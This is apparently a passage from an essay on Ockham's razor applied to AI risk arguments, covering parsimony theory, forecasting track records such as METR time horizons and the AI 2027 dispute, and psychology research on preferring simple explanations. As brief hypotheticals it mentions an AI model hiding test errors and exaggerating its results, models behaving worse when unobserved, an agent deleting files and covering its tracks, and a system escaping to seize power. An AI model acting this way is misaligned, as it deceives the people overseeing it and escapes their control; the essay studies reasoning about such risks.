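Norton himself thinks no universal principle of parsimony exists. When a preference for simplicity works, he argues, it works because of facts about the subject, and "simpler" is a convenient stand-in for those facts. Sober's position is similar. In *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's book of the same name, Steel writes that one of the book's main claims is that arguments from parsimony always rely on empirical assumptions that depend on the context and could be wrong.

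Sober's lecture uses the tailbones of humans and monkeys as an example. If the two have a common ancestor, tailbones could have evolved once and been passed down to both. If they have separate ancestors, tailbones must have evolved twice. Common ancestry is simpler in this sense, and under assumptions that biologists often find plausible, it also makes the shared tailbones more probable. But Sober says that under other assumptions, separate ancestry would make the similarity more probable. Knowledge of how traits arise and how animals inherit them is what justifies the inference.

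Dubova and colleagues give a medical example. If most untested drugs turn out to have no effect, it is sensible to start by assuming that any given one has none. Aspirin already has proven effects on the body, so it is more reasonable to expect several side effects than none. "No further effects" is the simpler hypothesis in both cases, but the background facts support it only for the untested drug.

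### From "not shown" to "not real"

Sober distinguishes two versions of Ockham's razor. Suppose cause A is enough to explain an event, and someone suggests that cause B was also at work. A person who follows the *razor of silence* doesn't assert B, like an agnostic, while a person who follows the *razor of denial* asserts that B was absent, like an atheist.

The razor of silence needs no special assumption about simplicity, because "A" can't be less probable than "A and B". Denial has no such guarantee. Imagine a reviewer of a paper about an AI system that companies use to set prices. She is 90% sure that careless managers will cause some harm with it. The paper argues that the pricing systems will also react to one another and cause further harm, and she gives this a 30% chance if the managers are careless:

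- Careless managers cause harm: 90%
- They do, and the systems' reactions add to it: 27%
- They do, and the systems' reactions add nothing: 63%

Here denial is more probable than the paper's claim. If she gave the further harm a 70% chance, the last two figures would swap. Either way, the paper may have failed to prove its point, and she would be right to write "not shown" in her review. To write "not real" as well, she needs evidence about how pricing systems behave.

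A failed search can be that evidence, but only if the search was likely to find the effect if it existed. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the effect exists. A study finds nothing, which would happen 95% of the time if there were no effect. If the study had only a 20% chance of detecting a real effect, her probability that the effect exists falls from 50% to 46%. If it had a 90% chance, her probability falls to about 10%. A reviewer who concludes that an effect isn't real because a weak study didn't show it is treating that study like a strong one.

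Psychologists have used both razors. B. F. Skinner left inner states out of his explanations of behaviour without denying that they existed. C. Lloyd Morgan went further and said we should deny that an animal has a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain its behaviour. He thought Darwin's theory of evolution supported this rule, so he recognised that denial needed justification.

Even when people are careful to stay silent on whether a risk is real, their decisions can amount to denying it. OpenAI put autonomous replication on its research list because the threat model was immature, not because it had found the risk to be unreal. But its commitment to hold back a model doesn't cover risks on that list, so under that rule a release can go ahead as if the risk were absent. This may be sensible if the risk is small enough, but knowing that requires an estimate of the risk, which the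 razor of silence doesn't provide.

It can also be hard to tell which of two explanations is simpler. In experiments Sober describes, chimpanzees learned to reach for food in ways the experimenter couldn't see or hear. Sceptics say the chimpanzees only learned how experimenters behave, so there is no need to suppose that they also think about what experimenters see. Their opponents reply that this requires a different rule for each experiment, while a single ability to read minds would explain all the results.

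The same dispute could arise about an AI model that hides its errors in a coding test and exaggerates its results in a written report. One researcher might propose a single tendency to make its work look good. Another might propose two unrelated habits from different parts of its training. The first explanation is simpler in that it has fewer causes, and the second in that its causes are less sophisticated. The researchers would learn more by running a new test in which the general tendency would show up but the two habits would not.

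### When complex models predict better

Complex models have made some of the most impressive predictions in recent science. *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, by the philosopher of science Winsberg, uses AlphaFold as its main example. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Newton could predict a planet's orbit from a few equations because the details of its individual atoms make no difference at that scale, which physicists call scale separation. Proteins lack this separation because their shapes depend on many small forces between atoms that all matter at once. No simple set of laws predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, so AlphaFold learns from vast amounts of data instead. Winsberg concludes that simple theories may suit some parts of reality, but there is no reason to insist that they suit all of it.

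A simple model of AI risk is more likely to work when the details average out. A million users making unrelated mistakes may produce a steady, predictable rate of accidents. A few companies that watch one another and move up their releases in response may not, because a single decision can change what all the others do.

Dubova and colleagues explain that a simple model may be unable to capture the truth, however much data it has, if it leaves out something important. They cite a demonstration with LEGO sets, in which the estimated relationship between a set's price and the minimum age printed on the box can be positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. A model without those variables is easier to read, but someone who uses it to explain prices could get even the direction of the relationship wrong.

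The usual defence of simple models is that complex ones overfit, which is true only up to a point. Dubova and colleagues describe an exception called *double descent*, in which a model's errors on new data can rise as researchers add parameters, then fall again once it has many more parameters than data points. In one illustration, researchers fit polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 to noisy data from a cubic curve. The cubic predicts well, as expected, but so does the polynomial of degree 1,000.

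The explanation seems to be how computers fit these models. When a model has more parameters than data points, a huge number of curves can pass through all the points. Common fitting methods tend to find smooth ones that also do well on new data, even without an explicit preference for smoothness. Simplicity may therefore still play a role, but through the fitting procedure, which a parameter count doesn't measure. Dubova and colleagues suggest judging the simplicity of the whole modelling process instead of the model alone.

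Scientists can also keep several models instead of choosing one. Climate researchers combine dozens of models from different groups, which improves their forecasts, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025). Some of the models contradict one another, but Dubova says researchers use them all because each captures some aspect of the world.

A simple model that is wrong can mislead scientists when they decide what to study, as well as when they interpret results. In a computer simulation by Dubova and others, artificial scientists with imperfect models chose experiments either on the basis of those models or at random. Random experiments led to more accurate models in every setting the researchers tried. This illustrates the risk, but it is only a simulation, and real experiments cost money, so scientists shouldn't start choosing them at random.

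*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) gives the best reply in defence of parsimony, which concerns the set of hypotheses a learner considers. Suppose a bank wants to predict from income who will repay a loan. If it considers only rules of the form "everyone above some income repays", then with two customers it has no rule that fits the case where only the poorer one repays. If it also considers rules of the form "everyone between two incomes repays", it can fit any pattern for two customers, but with three it can't fit the case where only the poorest and the richest repay.

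The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of cases for which the set can match every possible pattern. It is 1 for the cut-offs and 2 for the ranges. If the VC dimension is finite, enough data guarantees that the rule that best fits past cases will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the set. The lower the dimension, the less data the bank needs for an equally strong guarantee. If the set can match every pattern in any number of cases, a perfect fit to past cases doesn't guarantee anything about new ones.

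This is an advantage for simplicity, and it doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But the guarantee only compares a rule with the others in the same set. If repayment depends mostly on whether people keep their jobs, the best income rule may still be poor. Sterkenburg therefore says that prior knowledge has to limit the push towards simplicity. The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the theory doesn't seem to explain why large neural networks do so well.

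However, Dubova and colleagues leave open how well very complex models work in entirely new settings. AlphaFold learned from vast amounts of data, and climate forecasters can compare their models with measurements. The credibility of these models doesn't extend to a complicated argument about an event that has never happened.

### Events with no precedent

Akaike's criterion is the hardest of these justifications to apply to an unprecedented catastrophe. It needs a large set of data and a source that could produce more of it, and a disaster that has never happened has neither. Even as an analogy, it can mislead people into treating premises like parameters. An adjustable parameter makes a good fit less impressive because it lets a model fit more outcomes, whereas a premise adds a claim that critics could show to be false. Extra premises weaken an argument because each might be false, but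 multiplying their probabilities already accounts for that, so a reviewer who also deducts for complexity counts the same fault twice.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson extends the idea of overfitting from statistics to theories in general, as 3:16 AM's *Williamson On Overfitting* explains. A theorist who adds a clause for every awkward example may end up fitting the theory to errors. McIntyre (2026) replies in *Parsimony and Overfitting* that this comparison doesn't justify parsimony in philosophy. Simple theories protect against random noise, but when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually systematic bias, which parsimony doesn't correct. The same is probably true of much of the debate about AI risk. If everyone in a field works on single models and nobody studies how institutions respond to them, their judgments may all be wrong in the same direction, and preferring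 the simplest account of those judgments would preserve the mistake.

The penalty on flexible hypotheses carries over better, because it applies wherever people make predictions in advance. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that the next generation of AI models will behave worse when nobody seems to be watching, and 10% each to no change and to an improvement. Another has a theory that fits all three results equally well, which amounts to a one-third chance of each. If behaviour gets worse, the evidence favours the specific forecast by 2.4 to 1. If behaviour doesn't change, it favours the vague theory by 3.3 to 1.

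This calculation doesn't depend on the number of steps in the forecaster's argument. A long account of how markets and governments might give up control to AI could make very specific predictions about what people will see along the way, while "AI will turn out to be dangerous" is short but fits almost anything. Barnett and his co-authors were objecting to this kind of flexibility when they complained about unfalsifiable stories of doom, and their objection is fair whatever the length of the warning. But the test can only use predictions about what happens before the catastrophe, so nobody can score a theory in time if it makes none.

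Kelly's argument is a sensible guide to the order of research. A team that finds a model misbehaving can first check for a bug in the test and, if there isn't one, investigate whether the model has learned to deceive. This works because the team loses only a few days if it has to change its mind. A company deciding whether to release a system can't use the same reasoning if the evidence that would change its mind is an irreversible disaster, because the harm from a single mistake matters far more than how often the company changes its mind.

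Norton's view is the most useful for judging arguments about the unprecedented, because it asks people who prefer a simpler story to name a fact that makes it more likely. Suppose an author warns that AI will slowly weaken several institutions, and a reviewer rejects the warning as too complicated. The author can ask what makes the simpler story more likely. Perhaps the reviewer believes that most predicted harms from new technology never appear, or that institutions usually notice slow damage and correct it. People can look for evidence on both points. The author might also reply that AI would weaken the institutions that are supposed to correct the damage. If the reviewer can't name any such fact, the warning's complexity is a reason to doubt it only because one of its steps may be false.

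The background facts may also justify starting with less confidence in a single warning than in the risk as a whole. A detailed story about how AI could cause harm is like an untested drug, since people can invent many such stories and most will probably come to nothing. Expecting a powerful, widely used AI system to have some harmful effect nobody predicted is more like expecting aspirin to have side effects.

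## Comparing how simple and complex forecasts have done

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) compiles 97 comparisons of the accuracy of simple and complex forecasting methods, drawn from 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. Across the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

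### What the 2015 review counted as simple

Green and Armstrong call a forecasting method simple if the people using the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. One of their simple models of US presidential elections gives equal weight to 27 variables. Its errors were 48% smaller than those of a typical established model, which has fewer variables but weights them statistically. Green and Armstrong also count splitting a problem into parts as a way of simplifying it. Their review is therefore evidence against methods that users can't understand, but it provides little evidence about arguments with many causes or steps.

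Green and Armstrong judged for themselves which methods were simple. They published their ratings, called the assessments crude and didn't claim to have found every study. Brighton and Gigerenzer, writing in the same journal issue, disagreed that averaging several forecasts is a simple method. Researchers who had written a paper on neural networks disputed the review's analysis of their results. When Green and Armstrong asked forecasters for contrary evidence, most of the studies they received equated complexity with the number of variables, so those studies didn't meet the review's definition. The 81 comparisons also include near-ties, so they don't show that simple methods won 84% of the time.

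Most of the comparisons concern extrapolating a series of numbers, such as monthly sales. Only four test human judgment, which is closer to what people use when they assess a warning about AI. In one experiment, naval postgraduates and novices predicted decisions in nine conflicts by thinking through each party's role and strategy. Both groups did little better than guessing, which would have been right 28% of the time. When other people acted out the roles, forecasts based on their decisions had 41% less error. This is a reason to doubt anyone who claims to have worked out in their head how companies, governments and AI systems will react to one another, though it doesn't mean those reactions are unimportant.

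Green and Armstrong also argue that academics reward complexity. In one experiment they cite, 200 readers with postgraduate degrees rated a research abstract higher when it included an irrelevant equation. People who judge research could therefore favour papers that look sophisticated and still reject arguments with many interacting causes.

### Forecasting competitions and machine learning

In the Makridakis (M) competitions, entrants predict the later values of many data series without seeing them. Green and Armstrong calculated that simple methods had 34% less error than complex ones in the first competition, 27% less in the second and only about 1% less in the third. They suggest that the gap shrank because entrants had learned to submit simpler methods. The complex methods may also have improved.

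Neural networks did badly at first. In a competition whose results appeared in 2011, the typical neural network forecast was 4% less accurate than predicting no change. Makridakis and his colleagues later compared eight machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones, and the simpler methods still did better, according to The Global Treasurer's *“Simple” forecasting methods are still better* (2018).

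The M4 competition, held the same year, covered 100,000 time series. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the average forecast of three simple statistical methods. But the winner, which combined a neural network with a standard statistical technique, beat that average by nearly 10%. In the M5 competition in 2020, entrants predicted sales of thousands of Walmart products. The winning team averaged the forecasts of several machine-learning models and beat the best standard method by more than 20%, but fewer than one team in ten beat that method.

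Green and Armstrong wrote that they knew of no forecasting problem that had needed complex methods, but M5 later provided one. The M5 teams had years of daily sales data for many related products, so they could train models on patterns the products shared and test them on data held back for that purpose. Someone forecasting the arrival of a new kind of AI has far less data to learn from.

### Experts with one big idea

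For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Using Isaiah Berlin's terms, he called experts who explain most events with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas foxes. The foxes' forecasts were more accurate. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own fields, where they had the most material for defending their idea. Experts whom the media consulted more often tended to be less accurate.

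Simple statistical rules outperformed both groups of experts, so this is weaker evidence for complexity than it looks. A rule such as "next year will be like this year" is simple because it involves little calculation, whereas a hedgehog's theory is simple because it has few causes, and it can still produce bold forecasts. A hedgehog who believes that nationalism destroys every multi-ethnic state may predict that one will collapse within five years, while the rule predicts that it will survive. The rule isn't biased by a favourite theory, and most states survive most five-year periods. Tetlock's study doesn't support using the simplest possible rule either, because more sophisticated statistical models did better still.

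Averaging forecasts is a simple procedure that can make use of many ideas. Suppose three economists forecast inflation of 2%, 5% and 8%, each using a different theory, and it turns out to be 4%. They miss by 2, 1 and 4 points, or 2.3 on average. The average of their forecasts is 5%, which misses by only 1 point, because their errors partly cancel. If all three had used the same theory and forecast 8%, averaging wouldn't have helped.

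### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

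Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

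The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6/2.3), although both groups thought the result unlikely. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't just pessimistic about technology in general.

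Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but there was no sign that it beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

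Forecasts were more accurate in a later survey, which asked 421 respondents to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected rapid AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. The forecasts were too high on a coding benchmark and too low on computer-use and cybersecurity benchmarks, where some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Respondents also expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Extending a trend would not have corrected this error. Many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

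### Extending the trend in AI capabilities

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour. On a chart where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the horizon by the same amount, steady doubling appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend.

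Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which part of the past to extend. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months in the most recent data. Over the next 20 months, the slower rate implies a sevenfold increase and the faster rate more than a fiftyfold one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's chart showed a doubling every four months before it was updated in November 2026. If that rate held for the whole 20 months, horizons grew 32-fold, so the forecast from the long-run trend was much too low and the forecast from the recent data was somewhat too high.

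The growth rate of METR's AI time horizons is easier to establish than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) changed how METR treats uncertainty about the time people need for each task. The horizons' doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

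A good forecast of benchmark scores also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of useful work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Anyone who extends the benchmark trend to predict when AI will replace researchers is assuming that this gap will close or won't matter.

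### The dispute over "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, acknowledges in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is worth working out specific possibilities even if any particular one is unlikely. The title misled people about what the authors expected. Most of the authors thought the main events would come later than in the scenario, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

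The authors supported the scenario with computer models of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, concentrates on a curve to which the authors gave roughly 40% probability. The first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before:

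4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, so it reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, even if today's horizon is a nanosecond. It could still be useful over a shorter period. The authors chose an accelerating curve because they thought going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks would probably be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. But that is a judgment about AI systems nobody has built, and it had a large effect on the forecast.

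titotal also objected that METR had only 11 data points, while the models had at least nine adjustable parameters. Two different curves with three parameters each fitted the points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points, titotal drew six curves that put superhuman coders anywhere from less than a year away to never. This is the flexibility that makes a good fit weak evidence. One part of the published analysis, a curve fitted to scores on a research benchmark, didn't feed into the simulations at all, because the forecasters had entered their own estimates instead.

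Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They accepted that a graph they had shared didn't represent their model, and Lifland agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. But they argued that a model should include important influences that nobody can yet measure, because leaving one out, such as the effect of AI on AI research, amounts to assuming that it is zero. They also considered their model the best available. titotal declined to offer a rival model and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. One commenter thought that if forecasters choose the curve and its parameters by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand.

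In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph. So the scenario was too fast overall, but a fast version of the complicated model predicted time horizons better than METR's seven-month line did. One year of accurate predictions doesn't show that the model's structure is right, because very different curves can look alike over a year.

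An older model, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, erred in the other direction. It estimated when human-level AI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with various biological quantities. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* says that even 2043 now looks late, and that self-improvement has barely begun to have effects, so leaving it out can't explain the original error.

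### The November 2026 update

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was relying less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and said the better modelling made them somewhat more confident.

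Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

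They reached this forecast by setting several simple extrapolations beside the detailed model:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reported speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Detailed model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

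The detailed model did badly on the speedup. If a rival model had given that outcome a 20% chance, the result would favour the rival by at least 5 to 1. But the simple methods didn't predict the speedup either, because they were chosen and run after it was known. Their rough agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they draw on overlapping data about the same few companies. METR's estimate is uncertain too. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and at the low end the August model would have missed by much less.

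The choice between the methods depends on whether AI's contribution to research will keep accelerating progress. The extrapolations of research judgment and automated tasks omit this feedback, which is one reason they give later dates. The detailed model includes it, but the authors have little data on how strong it is. Keeping only the runs that fit also doesn't explain why the others failed. Their preliminary search for the cause of the error reached no firm conclusion.

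### Risks that have never occurred

These tests all concern quantities that people can measure repeatedly, or events that clearly either happen or don't by a certain date. Green and Armstrong claim that simple methods also suit unusual events, but their main example is how many people would take up two new government programmes. Forecasters could look for similar programmes, but there are no earlier societies that handed most of their decisions to AI for them to study.

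A track record can even favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster correctly says 1% while another says 0%. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so in each year without a catastrophe the first forecaster gets a penalty of 0.0001 and the second gets none. There is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of 20 such years in a row, which would leave the second forecaster with the better record. If the catastrophe then killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct that record.

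*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the same difficulty with forecasting tournaments: feedback on extreme risks is slow, and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Accuracy on near-term questions is one possible substitute, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament it was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. A funder therefore can't settle a disagreement about extinction risk by siding with whoever did best on the tournament's 38 resolved questions.

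Forecasters can still build a track record on some steps in a complicated warning. If the warning depends on companies letting AI approve more loans each year, a forecaster can predict the share AI will approve next year and check whether the prediction was more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming no change or a continued trend. If the forecaster repeatedly does worse than those rules, people should trust that step less. But even a perfect record on loans wouldn't show whether people could take the decisions back once the harm became clear.

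## Allowing for the pull of arguments that are easy to follow

When no track record can settle a disagreement about AI risk, people rely more on how convincing each argument seems. An explanation can seem convincing for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is to be true, such as having few causes or sounding familiar. Psychologists have measured several of these effects, mostly in students and online volunteers, and not all of the effects favour simple arguments.

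### One disease or two

Tania Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms. A second always causes only the sore minttels and a third only the spots, so an alien with both of those diseases would have the same symptoms. When Lombrozo didn't tell the students how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That was reasonable, because if the diseases are equally common and strike independently, having one is more likely than having two.

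Her next experiment supplied the numbers. It had 144 participants in eight groups, and each group saw a different set of base rates, meaning how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. The chance of the single disease is then 50/750, or 6.7%. The chance of the pair is:

(268/750) × (280/750) ≈ 13.3%

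Although the pair was twice as likely, 67% of that group chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as likely, 39% did. Across the groups, 69% solved a maths problem that needed the same kind of multiplication as this choice did, but they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair.

In a third experiment, 108 people watched screens of aliens being tested for each disease instead of reading the totals. The table shows the share of people who chose the single disease in each experiment.

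| Single disease compared with the pair | Printed numbers | Screens of aliens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 times as likely | 94% | 96% |
| 0.9 times as likely | 89% | 59% |
| Half as likely | 67% | 56% |
| A tenth as likely | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo fitted a curve to the choices people made using the printed numbers. As a group, they responded to changes in the base rates about as much as they should have. But they chose as if they had started with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the single disease, a prior of about 79% (margin of error 69% to 86%), on top of whatever the numbers supported. For the people who watched the screens, the prior was 68%, or about 2 to 1. The base rates already account for how unlikely it is to have two diseases at once, so the students were counting that twice. A reviewer can do the same with an argument's extra steps.

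These figures describe groups, because Lombrozo treated the share of people who chose the single disease as if it were a probability. The result doesn't mean that each student held odds of 4 to 1. Some may have ignored simplicity altogether, and others may have ignored the numbers.

An extra factor of 4 can still reverse a conclusion. Suppose an AI agent deletes some of a company's files, and there is a gap in the log of its actions. One engineer thinks the agent was covering its tracks, which would explain both facts. Another thinks it misread an instruction and the logging software happened to crash. Say the company's records make the two-part explanation three times as likely, so the single cause deserves a probability of 25%. Someone who adds the extra factor gets:

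odds = (1/3) × 4 = 4/3, or a probability of 4/7 ≈ 57%

They now think the agent probably hid what it did. With a factor of 2, they would give this explanation 40%, which is still too high but no longer reverses the conclusion. The simpler explanation is the alarming one here, so a preference for fewer causes can lead people to exaggerate a warning about AI as well as to dismiss one.

In her last experiment, Lombrozo told participants roughly how many aliens had both diseases, so they didn't need to multiply. The pair was one and a half times as likely as the single disease, and only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of people who saw the same base rates without that total. She asked another group, also without the total, for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, and 46% chose the single disease, which wasn't a statistically significant change from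 61%. The preference therefore seems strongest when people don't know the probability of the whole explanation, as is usual when judging an unprecedented risk.

### When people prefer more causes

A good explanation has to be likely in itself and also fit the evidence. A patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache might have a cold, which is common but doesn't usually cause stomach aches. An allergy together with a stomach virus is rarer but fits both symptoms. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation is likely in itself, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence.

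They tested this with questions about diseases in elves. They told participants which diseases *can* cause which symptoms, but not how often. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have a single disease or a pair of diseases, on a scale running five points in each direction. On average, this group leaned 2.2 points towards the single disease. Another group judged whether an elf with the single disease or one with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms, and leaned 1.4 points towards the pair, though the description supported neither group's answer.

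The preference for a single cause also depends on the subject and on how reliably causes produce their effects. When diseases always caused their symptoms, people leaned 3.8 points towards the single disease. When diseases caused them only some of the time, people leaned between 2.5 and 3 points, even though the researchers had set the percentages so that both explanations fitted equally well. In another study, people leaned towards a single cause by 2.8 points for physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, 1.8 for social systems such as volleyball teams, and 1.2 for social systems whose causes worked only some of the time.

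Lombrozo's factor of 4 comes from diseases that always cause their symptoms. It is probably too high for an argument about how companies and governments will respond to AI, which involves social causes with uncertain effects. But even in the social cases, people leaned towards one cause overall.

People may prefer explanations with several causes when the events are familiar. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* discusses research on everyday explanations by Zemla and colleagues, who concluded that people want enough causes to make an outcome seem inevitable. If that is right, extra causes could make an explanation more appealing even when those causes are false. The commentary suggests that people may instead have learned that such events usually have several causes. In that case, the preference should make them more accurate.

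The way the causes combine matters too. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation with one of three structures. The examples here are invented:

- Two separate effects: a data centre loses both power and cooling, and the explanation is either one flood or two unrelated faults. People's preference for the single cause was strongest here.
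- One effect that needs two causes together: the power fails either because of one flood, or because the grid went down and the backup generator didn't start. The preference for the single cause was modest.
- One effect with two causes that are each enough: the power fails either because of one flood, or because of a fire and a sabotaged cable, either of which would have cut it. Here people preferred two causes.

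When the researchers specified the probabilities and made them equal, the preference for simplicity weakened, and the preference for complexity sometimes reversed.

These results suggest that readers may be mildly reluctant to accept an argument with extra required steps, but drawn to one that lists several routes to disaster, each sufficient on its own. They can be drawn to it too much, since saying that a fire and a sabotaged cable both happened claims more than saying that at least one did. The participants were also explaining a past event, and people may judge forecasts differently.

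When people judge how simple an explanation is, they seem to count only the causes it leaves unexplained. For example, Billy is tired and losing weight, which could be because he has trouble sleeping and has lost his appetite. If depression caused both of those problems, the explanation has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. If they arose separately, it has two causes, both unexplained. In experiments with alien diseases, Pacer and Lombrozo's *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* found that people preferred explanations with fewer unexplained causes, rather than fewer causes in total. An author who traces changes in markets, states and culture back to competition between AI developers may therefore make gradual disempowerment seem simpler, but this makes disempowerment more probable only if competition does drive all of those changes.

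### Detail that makes a story seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how likely the United States was to break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. As Lombrozo recounts, people judged this more likely when the question added that the break followed a Soviet invasion of Poland. But the detailed story can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break could also happen in other ways.

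Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. The break is easier to believe when the invasion provides a reason for it. Lombrozo describes related findings. In one, people who came up with possible explanations for an event judged it more probable. In another, jury decisions depended on whether witnesses testified in random order or in the order of the story.

This can coexist with a preference for fewer causes. The students in Lombrozo's study chose between complete explanations of the same symptoms, while the invasion supplied a cause for an event that had been described without one. In the same way, a month-by-month scenario such as "AI 2027" may seem more probable than the bare claim that AI will become superintelligent in 2027, although the scenario is only one of the ways the claim could come true. A story in which a single system escapes and seizes power may be more convincing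 both because it has one main cause and because it has a plot. An account of many institutions weakening together has more causes and usually no plot. If a good writer gave it one, readers might believe it too readily.

### Repetition, print and reasoning

*Processing fluency* is how easy a statement feels to read and understand. Repeating a statement or printing it more clearly can make it easier to process. An argument with fewer steps is also easier to follow. But these are different changes, and evidence about one isn't evidence about the others.

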